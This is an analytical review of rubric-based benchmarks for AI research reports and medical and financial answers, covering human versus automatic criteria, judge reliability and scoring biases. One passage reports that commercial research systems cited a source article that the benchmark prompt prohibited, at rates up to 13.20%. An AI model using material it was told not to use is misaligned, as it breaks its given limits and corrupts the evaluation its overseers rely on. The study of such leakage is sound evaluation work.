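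Expert criteria in other fields also have faults. *Rubricon* left out the chemistry tasks in ProfBench because some criteria were vague or hedged and their requirements for numerical precision were inconsistent. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) notes that the expert rubrics in FrontierFinance, a financial benchmark, list many facts that weren't asked for in the question. Scoring a generator on how closely it matches these rubrics would reward it for repeating their faults.

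The most informative test compares human criteria with criteria from another source that are about equally accurate. Sun and colleagues built a bank of about a thousand criteria from pairs of better and worse answers, and a selector that picks a few for each request. On RubricBench, the same judge scored 82.8% with these criteria and 83.1% with the human ones. Some of the answer pairs used to build the bank came from the same collection as some of the RubricBench pairs. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the bank could still reflect the tastes of the people who labelled both sets.

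The two sets of criteria were nearly equally accurate but made mostly different mistakes. They disagreed on 26.8% of pairs. The human criteria were wrong on 194 pairs and the learned ones on 197, but both were wrong on only 42. If their errors were unrelated, both would be expected to be wrong on about 33.

Some of the human criteria led to wrong verdicts because they put too much weight on details. For a request to write part of a light novel, the verdict depended on whether the answer named a particular breakfast item, although the preferred answer told a more coherent story. For a short email reply, the human criteria favored a long answer that raised topics the user hadn't mentioned.

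The learned criteria had more basic gaps. When a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the learned criteria scored an answer with tidy suggestions above one that did the rewriting. A human criterion required the revised text. The human criteria were also clearly better on safety, at 92.5% against 83.8%. Given these serious advantages, it makes sense to use human criteria as the main reference. But a disagreement with them doesn't prove that the model is wrong, so both criteria should be examined when they differ.

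A fair standard would also account for how much people differ from one another. Two annotators independently wrote each RubricBench list, so Zhang and colleagues could have calculated one person's recall of the other's criteria, but they report results only for the merged list. Choi and colleagues' study provides a rough comparison. Of the two policy experts who worked unaided, one listed 38% of the other's topics and the other listed 57%. CheckEval's recall of 54% falls within that range, although the task was different and only two people took part. Without a proper human baseline, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining 46% is a failure of the model rather than the ordinary difference between two people's lists.

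## Can human work be reduced or moved elsewhere?

Human-written criteria have faults, but they still work much better than those models write from the request alone. Four teams have tried to narrow that gap without having anyone write a rubric for each task. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used experts once, to check that models could replace them as graders. Sun and colleagues learned criteria from people's choices between answers. For *FinAutoRubric*, financial experts wrote general guidance that models apply to every new question. In *Rubricon*, a model drafted and refined rubrics by itself, sometimes with reference material from experts.

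### Experts check the judges

Luan and colleagues took 104 questions, such as whether Aluminum Corporation of China has long-term investment value, from users of a financial research service. Ten research systems answered each question, and models drafted 14,450 criteria (about 139 per question) from the resulting 1,040 reports.

Two filters then cut the list. The first kept a criterion only if three judge models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) agreed on it for all ten reports, which left 3,687 criteria. The second removed criteria that every report met or every report failed, which left 2,600, an average of 25 per question. This second filter widened the gap between the best and worst systems' scores from 26 to 36 points but didn't change the systems' ranking.

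To justify leaving experts out of this process, Luan and colleagues had three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, grade a sample of 4,052 criterion-report pairs. The analysts' majority verdict matched the models' on 90.4% of the pairs. The match was 98.7% on the 2,867 pairs where both panels were unanimous, which implies about 70% on the rest. Even so, a model and an analyst agreed slightly more often (85%) than two analysts did (81%), so the models seem adequate substitutes for analysts as graders.

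The analysts judged whether reports met the criteria, but they weren't asked whether each criterion was necessary or what the rubric had left out. Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative, not proven correct. The unanimity rule favours criteria that are easy to apply, and these can be trivial.

Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had already labelled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.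 At the same correlation, a panel of three would be worth 1.7 votes. Kohli used older models than Luan and colleagues did and included many items that people disagree on, so the error rate probably doesn't apply to their panel. When that panel was unanimous, the analysts unanimously contradicted it in only 38 cases.

### People choose between answers

Sun and colleagues started from a different kind of human judgement: people's choices between two answers to the same request, taken from the public dataset HelpSteer3. For each of about 36,600 pairs of answers, a model proposed criteria that the preferred answer met better than the other. After merging and pruning, 1,024 criteria remained.

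The system compares two answers by adding up its verdicts:

margin = sum of (relevance to the request × general weight × verdict)

The verdict on a criterion is +1 if only the first answer passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. It then rises by 0.25 if the judge thinks the first answer is better on that criterion, or falls by 0.25 if the judge thinks the second is. Suppose two criteria apply, with combined weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Only the first answer passes the first criterion, and it is also better on it, so the verdict is 1.25. Both answers pass the second criterion, but the second answer is better on it, so the verdict is −0.25. The margin is 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.65, so the first answer wins.

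Training adjusts relevance and weight so that the answers people preferred score higher. After each of the first two rounds, the system selects the pairs it got wrong or barely got right. For the requests in those pairs, a model writes new answers that look plausible but are worse than the preferred one, then drafts more criteria from the differences. For a new request, the system chooses six criteria before it sees any answers.

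On RubricBench, the same judge had scored 24.1 points lower with its own criteria than with human criteria. With the learned criteria, it came within 0.3 points of its score with human criteria, closing 99% of the gap. The bank also worked for judges it wasn't trained with. Five judges averaged 80.6% with the bank and 57.3% with criteria they wrote themselves.

Most of this gain depends on the weights. When Sun and colleagues gave the same six criteria equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%, which closes only 22% of the gap. With only the highest-weighted criterion, accuracy was 81.5%. So the system usually picks the better answer based on one criterion. This is fine for choosing between two answers, but an unweighted rubric like the one in DeepResearch Bench II would lose most of the benefit.

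It's also unclear what the system is detecting. Sun and colleagues found that fewer than one in a thousand of the criteria selected on RubricBench were about code, although about 24% of its pairs are coding requests. Safety criteria made up 32%, although only 7% of the pairs concern safety. Yet accuracy on coding pairs was 83.4%. This may be because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept many pairs in which the worse answer was longer or more polished. A criterion that favours short, plain answers could often pick the better one without checking whether the code works.

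Results on three ordinary preference benchmarks fit this explanation. The judge averaged 87.2% with the learned criteria and 87.0% without any. The criteria raised its accuracy on precise instructions from 67.5% to 81.9%, but made it worse on safety in both benchmarks that report safety separately, in one case by 11 points.

The human work in this design is large but reusable. If each choice in HelpSteer3 took five minutes, the pairs would represent about 3,000 hours, slightly more than all of ResearchRubrics took. Sun and colleagues didn't have to pay for those hours, and new requests require no more human work. But the bank's criteria depend on what the pairs contain. HelpSteer3 has few pairs about refusing a request, so only 33 of the criteria concern safety. Of the 159 about code, 118 concern its format, because format often separated the two answers.

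### Experts write the guidance once

*FinAutoRubric* had experts do more work at the start. They wrote ten principles for investment research. For example, figures must refer to the right company and period, and a causal claim needs a plausible mechanism and the right timing. Models then sorted analysts' questions into recurring tasks and used the principles to write general criteria for each task. Experts removed duplicate and unnecessary tasks, which left a "Task Bank" of 200 tasks and 1,224 criteria.

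When a new question arrives, the system goes through these steps:

- An agent separates the general task from the details, such as companies and dates, and looks for a match in the Task Bank. If there is none, it writes criteria from the principles.
- GPT-5.6 Sol researches the value that each criterion should state, using web searches and calculations, and only sources from before a set cutoff date.
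- Claude Opus 5, a model from another developer, reopens every source and repeats every calculation. It sends mistakes back for correction.
- Claude then reviews the rubric as a whole. A program checks that the points add up to 100 and that more than half of them reward what the user asked for.

If the system can't produce a rubric that passes all the checks, a person restarts it from the stage that failed. Otherwise nobody needs to read the rubric.

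The method produces criteria that specify content without needing an expert article to extract them from. The developers tested it on three financial benchmarks with expert rubrics, using answers from eight models to each question. The table compares it with the best result among five other automatic methods. Kendall's τ measures agreement with the experts' ranking of the answers.

| Benchmark | τ | Best other τ | Expert criteria matched, including the value | Best other match |
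|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 0.616 | 0.522 | 60.8% | 32.5% |
| FrontierFinance | 0.510 | 0.536 | 40.7% | 32.9% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 0.678 | 0.620 | 80.8% | 46.4% |

The rankings are only modestly better than those of simpler methods, but the advantage in stating the right values is much larger. On the last two benchmarks, the difference in ranking from the best competitor is within the margin of error, and on BigFinanceBench the interval for the lead over TICK just reaches zero.

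Qworld, a method that expands a question into scenarios and perspectives, matched 92% of the BigFinanceBench experts' criteria when a match only had to make the same demand, but 24% when the values in the criteria also had to be correct. It also had the lowest agreement with the experts' rankings on all three benchmarks. Criteria that only list the right topics evidently do little to distinguish a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

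The developers also removed parts of the system and repeated the BigFinanceBench test. Most of the measured benefit came from the reviews, in which one model checks another's work. Without them, the share of matched criteria fell from 60.8% to 41.9%, and the average difference from the experts' scores rose from 19.0 to 28.5 points. Removing the Task Bank had a much smaller effect, lowering the match to 56.0% and τ to 0.581. Skipping the step that separates the task from its details lowered τ to 0.485, but that version also lacked some of the later checks, and 11 of its 50 runs failed and counted as zero. Every version kept the experts' principles, so the test doesn't measure how much the human guidance contributed.

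### Which rubric would an analyst rather use?

Agreement with expert rubrics is a poor measure when those rubrics contain mistakes, so the developers also ran a blind comparison. For each of 45 questions, three analysts saw one rubric from the benchmark's experts and one from *FinAutoRubric*, and each chose the one they would rather grade with. They chose the automatic rubric in 107 of 135 cases and the experts' in 21, with 7 ties.

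The three analysts were in-house, and the Task Bank came from questions in-house analysts had asked, so the system may simply suit their way of working. Two of them also used an AI assistant to check figures, but the one who didn't still preferred the automatic rubric by 34 to 10.

Three of the 45 expert rubrics contained errors. The developers had confirmed two of them before the comparison, including a statement that revenue had fallen in two of Intel's divisions in 2024, when it had grown in both. An analyst found the third during the comparison, in a rubric that had apparently used Tesla's third-quarter car sales for the fourth quarter. The developers didn't publish a similar check of the values in their own rubrics, so the three errors don't show that the automatic rubrics are more accurate.

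One analyst thought the automatic rubrics gave too many points for inputs and intermediate steps, while another wanted more points for them so that a grader could see where a calculation went wrong. An institution could settle that disagreement in its guidance. Other faults were specific to individual questions. All three analysts objected to the rubric for a question about a change of chief executive at Sun Communities because it gave half the points for the new executive's name and start date, although most of the question was about the share price.

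A general principle about priorities didn't prevent that mistake, but anyone who read the finished rubric would probably have noticed it. For *FinDeepResearch* (2025), another financial benchmark, experts both designed the overall structure of the analysis and verified every reference report in two rounds, first correcting errors within sections and then checking the whole report for consistency. This takes far more time, and the Intel and Tesla errors show that individual review can also miss mistakes.

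One-time guidance works best for rules that apply repeatedly, such as using the right accounting period. It also makes updating easier, since the system can research new values for a later date, while experts would have to revise each rubric by hand. Reviewing every task works best for problems that depend on what a specific question is about. The developers don't report how many hours the guidance or the restarts took, so we can't tell how many rubrics the system must produce before it saves time overall.

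### A model refines its own drafts

*Rubricon* requires no preference labels and no written guidance from experts in the field. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics for a task, and a judge model tests them on five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one. Each criterion gets an "edge":

edge = strong model's pass rate − weak model's pass rate

If the strong model's answers pass a criterion 80% of the time and the weak model's pass it 30% of the time, the criterion's edge is 0.5. The system keeps the draft rubric with the highest average edge and adds useful criteria from the other drafts. It also adds criteria for any explicit demands in the request that the rubric doesn't cover. To find other gaps, it writes deliberately bad answers to see which faults the rubric misses, and an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric to see what that answer still lacks.

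Next, the system removes criteria that weak answers pass clearly more often than strong ones, and criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy. It then repeats the additions and removals.

The developers used both these rubrics and expert rubrics to score answers from eight other models, then compared the rankings. The figures below are averages over four benchmarks.

| Rubric | Correlation with experts' rankings | Criteria per task |
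|---|---|---|
| One draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| All five drafts merged | 0.402 | 103.2 |
| One round of additions and removals | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| Two rounds | 0.428 | 32.3 |
| Experts' own rubrics | – | 17.3 |

The best competing method, from Shen and colleagues' work on decomposing criteria, reached 0.393. Choosing the best of five drafts hardly helped. Merging all five did help, but it produced a rubric with over a hundred criteria. Refinement did slightly better than merging, with a third as many criteria. The finished rubrics are still nearly twice as long as the experts', and on consumer questions they average 25 criteria, compared with about seven in the experts' rubrics. A human reviewer would therefore have more to read than if an expert had written the rubric.

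This test also used some expert judgement. The system received physicians' answers as examples for HealthBench and experts' step-by-step reasoning for the legal and financial tasks in PRBench. Its correlation was highest on PRBench, perhaps because of the reasoning, but the developers don't report results without it.

The developers also tried comparing answers with an expert's reference answer and turning each difference into a criterion. They dropped this step because it treated the expert's particular choices as requirements. Extracting criteria from a single article carries the same risk.

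Removing criteria can weaken a rubric even when its correlation with physicians' rankings improves. In one HealthBench question, a user's friend has eaten peanuts and has a swollen throat and trouble breathing. The system removed a criterion against dangerous advice, such as telling the friend to walk, run or exercise, because a weak answer could easily pass it. After all the removals, the correlation with the physicians' ranking rose from 0.420 to 0.925. But a future answer that said to call an ambulance and also told the friend to keep walking might now lose no points for the advice to walk.

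### Finding what every model overlooks

The case of the woman in labour at a rural health post is a useful test of all four designs. Suppose physicians consider it important to raise her hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, but no model's response ever includes this step.

Under Luan and colleagues' design, the drafting models would probably never propose this criterion, because they work from reports that don't mention it. If one did, every report would fail it and the second filter would remove it. That filter removed 1,056 criteria that all ten reports met but only 31 that all ten failed. Some of those 31 may have been unreasonable, but others may have been requirements that current systems miss. At two and a half minutes each, an expert could read all 31 in less than an hour and a half.

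Luan and colleagues tested whether their choice of criteria was too closely tied to the ten systems. They selected criteria using only seven systems at a time, then ranked all ten. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.978 with the original ranking. But the models had already drafted the candidate criteria from all ten systems' reports, so the test can't show what would happen if a new system made a valuable point that none of the ten had made.

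Preferences can't reveal the missing advice either if both answers omit it. Even when a person chooses an answer because it includes the advice, a model still has to recognise that reason and put it into words. Comparing Sun and colleagues' bank of learned criteria with human rubrics did expose gaps of this sort. When a user pasted in 29 unlabelled numbers, the human rubric rewarded asking what they were, while the learned criteria favoured a confident calculation. The bank also had no criterion requiring a total to follow from the figures the user gave.

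*Rubricon* could keep the advice about the cord if one of its drafts included it, because it doesn't reject criteria just because every answer fails them. But its main test can't detect that such a criterion is missing. If all eight answers fail it, adding it to the physicians' rubric lowers every score in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The system's search for omissions depends on a model's knowledge of childbirth.

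Only the matching test for *FinAutoRubric* counts missing requirements directly. A criterion that appears in the experts' list but not in the automatic list lowers the match, even if every answer fails that criterion. On BigFinanceBench, 22% of the experts' criteria had no counterpart in the automatic list, even when the values didn't have to match. The test can only detect missing requirements that an expert thought of, and it needs expert rubrics for at least a sample of the tasks.

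### How strong is the case for automation?

The best argument for automation is that experts are imperfect too. They make factual errors, disagree about what to reward and, at about two minutes per criterion, can't trace many figures to their sources. *FinAutoRubric* has a second model trace every value to its source, and analysts usually preferred the resulting rubrics.

Automatic rubrics can also be useful without closely matching the experts' rubrics. *Rubricon* trained a small model on its rubrics for 1,204 HealthBench questions and tested it on 500 others using the physicians' criteria. The model's score rose by 20.5%, to 0.739, gaining about a third of the points it had been missing. When Skalnes and colleagues made small edits to answers to satisfy a model's rubric, the answers gained at most 11% of the physicians' criteria they lacked. Training changes a model's answers much more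 than a small edit does, which may explain the difference. *Rubricon* compares its result with another automatic method, which reached 0.708, but not with training on the physicians' own rubrics.

However, each design was tested in fields where people had already supplied a standard for comparison. Luan and colleagues had analysts to check the judges, and the other three teams had expert rubrics or recorded preferences. A team in a new field would have no such standard and couldn't tell whether its rubrics were as good. The measured agreement is also modest. With a correlation of 0.43, an automatic rubric could often favour the wrong system. *Rubricon* recommends that experts always review and improve the rubrics it produces, and expects this to take much less time than writing them from scratch.

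None of the four teams measured that last step. They could have given experts the finished rubrics and recorded what the experts added and deleted and how long the review took. The additions would be the most valuable result because they would show what the models had missed. However, experts who start from a finished list may miss some of the same things.

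## How reliably can finished criteria be graded, and which errors remain?

Even a carefully reviewed rubric gives inaccurate scores if the judge model applies it badly. To test the judging for DeepResearch Bench II, Li and colleagues had people grade ten reports, each against its own rubric. The reports came from several systems as PDF, Word, Markdown and web files. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the benchmark's original judge, matched 91.75% of the human verdicts and had an F1 score of 89.57.

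F1 measures agreement on one label, such as "met". Precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that people also gave, and recall is the share of people's "met" verdicts that the judge also gave:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy can mislead when one verdict is more common than the other. If people mark 60% of the criteria "not met", a judge that marks every criterion "not met" is 60% accurate, but its F1 for "met" is zero.

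### Batch size and choice of judge

Li and colleagues also varied how many criteria Gemini graded in one call.

| Criteria per call | Cost per task | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0.20 | 90.80% | 87.06 |
| 80 | $0.21 | 91.47% | 88.36 |
| 50 | $0.25 | 91.75% | 89.57 |
| 10 | $0.48 | 92.29% | 89.37 |
| 5 | $0.83 | 90.39% | 85.66 |

Small batches cost more because every call includes the report again. A rubric with 71 criteria needs two calls with batches of 50 and 15 calls with batches of five. Grading one system on all 132 tasks would cost about $33 with batches of 50 and $110 with batches of five. Li and colleagues chose 50, which had the best F1 at a moderate price.

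Two other judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had slightly lower accuracy than Gemini 2.5 Pro (88.36% and 89.45%) but much lower F1 (78.28 and 79.79). The size of the F1 gap is hard to interpret because the scores are probably averages over reports, so one report with few met criteria can have a large effect. If each score instead covered all the "met" verdicts together, Gemini 2.5 Pro's results would imply that people marked at least 35% of the criteria met, and GPT-5's would imply at most 33%. These figures conflict, since both judges were compared with the same human labels.

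### What ten reports can establish

Ten reports with average-sized rubrics would give about 713 verdicts. If the judge's errors were independent, the margin of error on 91.75% would be about two percentage points either way. But a judge that misreads a table will probably get every criterion about it wrong. Even a correlation of 0.05 between errors in the same report would widen the margin to about four points.

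The test is therefore good evidence that Gemini is a competent judge of these rubrics. It is too small to show which batch size is best, since the difference in accuracy between 50 and 10 criteria per call amounts to about four verdicts. It also covers at most 10 of the 132 tasks and would include only about 57 verdicts on presentation.

Accuracy also leaves open whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. Let s be the true share of criteria met, m the share of met criteria that the judge fails, and f the share of unmet criteria that it passes. Then

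reported score = s · (1 − m) + (1 − s) · f

Suppose a system actually meets 45% of the criteria and the judge is 91.75% accurate, so 8.25% of its verdicts are wrong. The reported score is 53.3% if all the errors are false passes and 36.8% if they are all false failures.

Errors that affect every system equally don't change the ranking, but they narrow the gaps between scores. If a grader fails 8.25% of the criteria that were met and passes 8.25% of those that weren't, a true difference of ten points appears as 8.35. Li and colleagues don't report how many errors were of each kind.

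### Two verdicts or three

Sharma and colleagues ran a much larger test for ResearchRubrics. Nine annotators graded 303 reports, three for each prompt, and could mark each criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The two-label results count "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Sharma and colleagues measured agreement by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for all the labels so that the most common label doesn't dominate. The ranges below cover reports from three research systems.

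| Judge | Macro F1, two labels | Macro F1, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.717–0.732 | 0.538–0.553 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.718–0.742 | 0.527–0.532 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.721–0.760 | 0.557–0.567 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good reports from bad. Their results do favour two labels, but the gap of almost 20 points exaggerates the advantage. An invented set of 100 verdicts shows why:

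| Person's verdict | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| Partially satisfied | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Not satisfied | 3 | 6 | 21 |

With three labels, the person and the judge agree on 70 verdicts and the macro F1 is 0.63. Counting "partially" as "not satisfied" turns 13 disagreements into agreements and raises the macro F1 to 0.83, although the original verdicts are unchanged. The "partially" label lowers the three-label score because its F1 is only 0.36 and it gets a third of the weight. Random verdicts also score higher with two labels (about 0.50) than with three (about 0.33) when all labels are equally common.

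Binary grading loses some information. Gemini's research system scored 67.7% under partial credit and 61.5% under binary grading, OpenAI's scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's scored 56.6% and 48.7%. If a criterion asks for three examples, a report that gives two gets the same binary verdict as one that gives none. Splitting the criterion into three would restore the difference, so binary grading loses much less information with atomic criteria than with broad ones.

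Splitting can't show how serious a failure is, however. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 binary criteria each, acknowledge that equal weights hide differences in clinical severity. They also worry that an average rewards answers that get scattered points right, so they give no credit for meeting fewer than ten criteria:

score = max(0, criteria met − 9) / 21

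An answer that meets nine criteria scores 0, one that meets ten scores 4.8%, and one that meets 20 scores 52.4%. The eleven tested models met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% on this measure. The threshold penalises answers that meet few criteria, but an answer can still pass it while missing the criterion that matters most for the patient's safety.

Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people much more on DeepResearch Bench II than on ResearchRubrics. An accuracy of 91.75% would correspond to a macro F1 of about 0.91 if people marked around 40% of the criteria as met. Content-bearing criteria probably explain part of the difference, since finding a stated fact in a report is easier than deciding whether the report draws its sources together. But different people graded different reports in the two tests, so we can't tell from this comparison how large that part is.

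### How wording changes the verdicts

Sharma and colleagues also tested two changes to the wording of criteria, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Adding a few short examples in brackets, such as a relevant study or policy, raised macro F1 by 1.2 to 2.8 points with two labels and by 2.5 to 3.6 points with three. Having a language model rewrite each criterion with extra qualifiers and examples lowered macro F1 by 19.3 to 21.6 points with two labels and by 15.0 to 18.8 points with three.

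After the rewriting, the two-label scores were between 0.508 and 0.564, only slightly better than random guessing. Both changes added examples, so examples alone can't explain the low scores. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. For example, a model might expand "Mentions side effects" into a demand for common and rare side effects with their frequencies. An answer that names two common side effects would then fail, though it would pass the original criterion.

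The annotators presumably graded against the original wording. If so, the judge was applying different requirements from theirs, and the fall doesn't mean it read the reports less well.

### Lenient on some criteria, strict on others

OpenAI compared the verdicts of HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, with those of physicians and found a macro F1 of about 0.71. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI summaries in Google's search results, repeated the check on 3,000 random examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians' verdicts, compared with 0.681 for physicians against one another.

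A judge can pass this test and still make many mistakes. Suppose each physician is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent. Two physicians then agree 74.5% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with a physician 78% of the time, and even a perfect judge agrees with a physician only 85% of the time.

The physicians' verdicts also cover only HealthBench's 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations, and not the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a project to build openly documented medical models, used OpenAI's full validation set to check another judge, Gemma-4-31B. The set has 29,511 judgements, each with verdicts from two to five physicians. Gemma scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

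Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues then had Gemma and a smaller judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, grade answers from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The table compares the resulting scores with those OpenAI published for the same model using GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Judge | All conversations | Hard conversations | Consensus criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
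| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

Gemma appears more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria for individual conversations and stricter on consensus criteria, so no single correction can convert one judge's scores into the other's. GPT-4.1 graded different answers from the same model, which may explain some of the difference. But Gemma and Qwen graded identical answers and still differed by 9.4 points overall and 15.8 on the hard conversations. By comparison, OpenAI's published score rose by only 4.6 points when the model used high instead of low reasoning effort.

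Good agreement with physicians on consensus criteria evidently doesn't guarantee comparable scores on the other criteria. DeepResearch Bench II could have a similar problem if a judge were strict about exact figures but lenient about analysis, so a validation test should report errors separately for each dimension. Judges on RubricBench also misapplied some correct human-written criteria.

Zheng and colleagues used two judges to deal with this uncertainty. The main judge, GPT-5.1, tends to be strict, which makes the scores conservative but not more accurate. The other is a small model trained on physicians' verdicts and tested on 82,500 verdicts about answers from models it hadn't seen in training. They kept GPT-5.1 as the main judge partly because it had not been trained on the benchmark's own labels.

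The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same fact. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* compares reports by a system from the Chinese company Meituan before and after three rounds of editing, using part of DeepResearch Bench II. The average score rose by 2.51 points. But in a report on hydroforming, a way of shaping metal, the unedited draft already contained most of the newly credited facts. The paper notes that a higher score need not mean that the editing added anything. Meituan's developers graded each report only once, so they couldn't measure how much of the gain came from changes in the judge's verdicts.

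### When a system finds the source article

Some errors would remain even if the judge applied every criterion perfectly. For example, a system might use the source article, which is freely available online. Li and colleagues prohibit this in the prompt but can't enforce it on commercial products, so they also check each finished report for citations of the article.

The leakage rate ranged from 0.24% for Grok to 13.20% for Qwen. The other six systems were below 5%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 4.54% and OpenAI's o3 at 2.67%. These are minimum estimates, because a system could read the article and cite something else, or remember the article from its training.

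The treatment of leaked answers also affects the score. Li and colleagues say they exclude them, while the LongCat report says each one is scored −1. The −1 may just be a code for exclusion, but applying it literally would lower the score. Suppose a graded report meets 35 of 70 criteria, and five of those 35 answers cite the blocked article. Excluding the five criteria gives 30/65, or 46.2%. Counting them as failures gives 30/70, or 42.9%, and scoring each as −1 gives 25/70, or 35.7%.

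Li and colleagues recommend blocking the article in the search tool instead. This would stop most direct copying, but it could also make some criteria impossible to meet, because an original finding may appear nowhere else. The LongCat developers try to prevent this when they build training tasks. For each factual criterion, they search for support on pages other than the source article. They keep the criterion if another page supports it fully, revise it if the support is partial, and drop it if they find none. The experts for DeepResearch Bench II checked that information was public, which is a weaker test because a criterion could pass even if the only public copy is in the blocked article.

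### Missing, outdated and unsupported facts

A report also loses credit when it gives a correct answer that the source left out. Human checks of the judge can't reveal this problem, because the annotators grade against the same criteria. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, physicians answered 285 of the cases and other physicians graded the answers, which met only 34% of the criteria. No model took part in the grading, so an overly strict judge model can't explain the low score. The physicians may have left out important points, or the criteria may require more than a good answer needs.

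Other criteria become wrong over time. Tasks on fast-moving subjects have cut-off dates, but these help only if the reviewers recognise which subjects change quickly. For example, a source article on the market for solid-state batteries will become outdated much faster than one on a Buddhist philosopher. Even with a cut-off date, a system has to find old figures on a web that increasingly shows new ones, and a real user would probably prefer the new ones.

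A correct fact can also have a bad citation. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements in Google's health summaries. The summaries' accuracy under the physicians' criteria was unrelated to how well their sources supported them. A criterion that covers only a fact can be met whether or not the citation supports it, so citations need a separate check. The study also shows the value of criteria for specific faults, since 22.2% of the summaries contained the inaccurate or harmful claim when their rubric listed one.

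### Longer reports meet more criteria

Longer reports have more chances to meet a criterion. Sharma and colleagues found correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for reports from Gemini's and OpenAI's research systems, so length would account for only 6% to 8% of the variation in scores. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a report with more relevant facts is usually longer.

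Length can matter much more when comparing systems. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues adjusted HealthBench scores with a formula from OpenAI's evaluation code:

adjusted score = score − 1.47 · (characters − 2,000) / 500

Medical training raised the score of Apertus-70B, an open model, from 39.4% to 49.3%, but also lengthened its average answer from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. After adjustment for length, the scores were 35.7% and 40.3%, so less than half of the gain remained. For two of the six trained models, the adjustment turned a gain into a loss.

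The formula penalizes useful and useless text equally, so it may overcorrect. It would also need changes before it could be used on research reports, because a 30,000-character report would lose 82 points. A fairer test would add irrelevant text to a report and check whether its score rises, which would separate the effect of length on the judge's score from the benefit of covering more facts.

### Corrections after release

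Mercor, a company that runs AI benchmarks, publishes a version of DeepResearch Bench II with two fewer tasks than the original and 143 fewer criteria, or 71.5 per missing task. That is almost exactly the average rubric size, so Mercor probably left out two whole tasks rather than removing faulty criteria throughout the benchmark.

The most likely reason is licensing. In May 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the dataset's blanket non-commercial licence with a licence label for each task. Only tasks 26 and 110 come from articles whose licences forbid commercial use. In the list of sources, these numbers match a review of inorganic corrosion inhibitors and an expert statement on physical activity among Chinese children. Dropping them would leave exactly 130 tasks that a company could use. But Mercor doesn't give a reason on its leaderboard page, and Li and colleagues had also promised to remove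 any article at its author's request.

Neither change shows whether the remaining criteria are correct. Checks of other published rubrics have found mistakes, such as factual errors in three of the 45 expert rubrics that *FinAutoRubric* used for comparison. Specialists could estimate the error rate in DeepResearch Bench II by checking a random sample of its 9,430 criteria. If they found ten faulty criteria in a sample of 200, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. At five minutes per criterion, checking the sample would take about 17 hours.

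Models would be a poor substitute for the specialists. A clinician reviewed 60 items from an early version of the training data for *MeditronFO* and judged 16.7% bad enough to reject. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report that two judge models found only three of six factual errors and one of four invented claims. Those items were medical questions and answers, but an auditor of rubrics would have to find the same kinds of mistake.

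Faulty criteria will matter more as systems improve. If 5% of the criteria are impossible to meet, a system that meets half of the rest scores 47.5% instead of 50%. A perfect system would score 95%, and the missing 5 points would look like a weakness of the system.

### Current scores

DeepResearch Bench II has also changed its judge and now uses GPT-5.5. Google announced that it would retire the previous judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in June 2026. In May 2026, the maintainer Ayanami0730 announced a switch to GPT-5.5 for the earlier benchmark in its code repository, *DeepResearch Bench*. Tests on 200 reports had shown that GPT-5.5 and two other candidates agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. Those tests don't show how well GPT-5.5 grades binary criteria, because the earlier benchmark scores reports differently.

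The table shows what happened when GPT-5.5 graded the original reports again.

| Research system | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 45.40 | 43.00 | −2.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.60 | 41.40 | −3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.98 | 39.98 | −2.00 |
| Doubao | 40.99 | 37.36 | −3.63 |
| Perplexity | 38.58 | 33.65 | −4.93 |

The systems ranked in the same order, and neither judge clearly favoured those from its own developer. Besides using a new judge, the second round left out reports that existed only as PDFs and ignored images in Word files. These omissions may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro's presentation score fell from 90.24 to 77.98.

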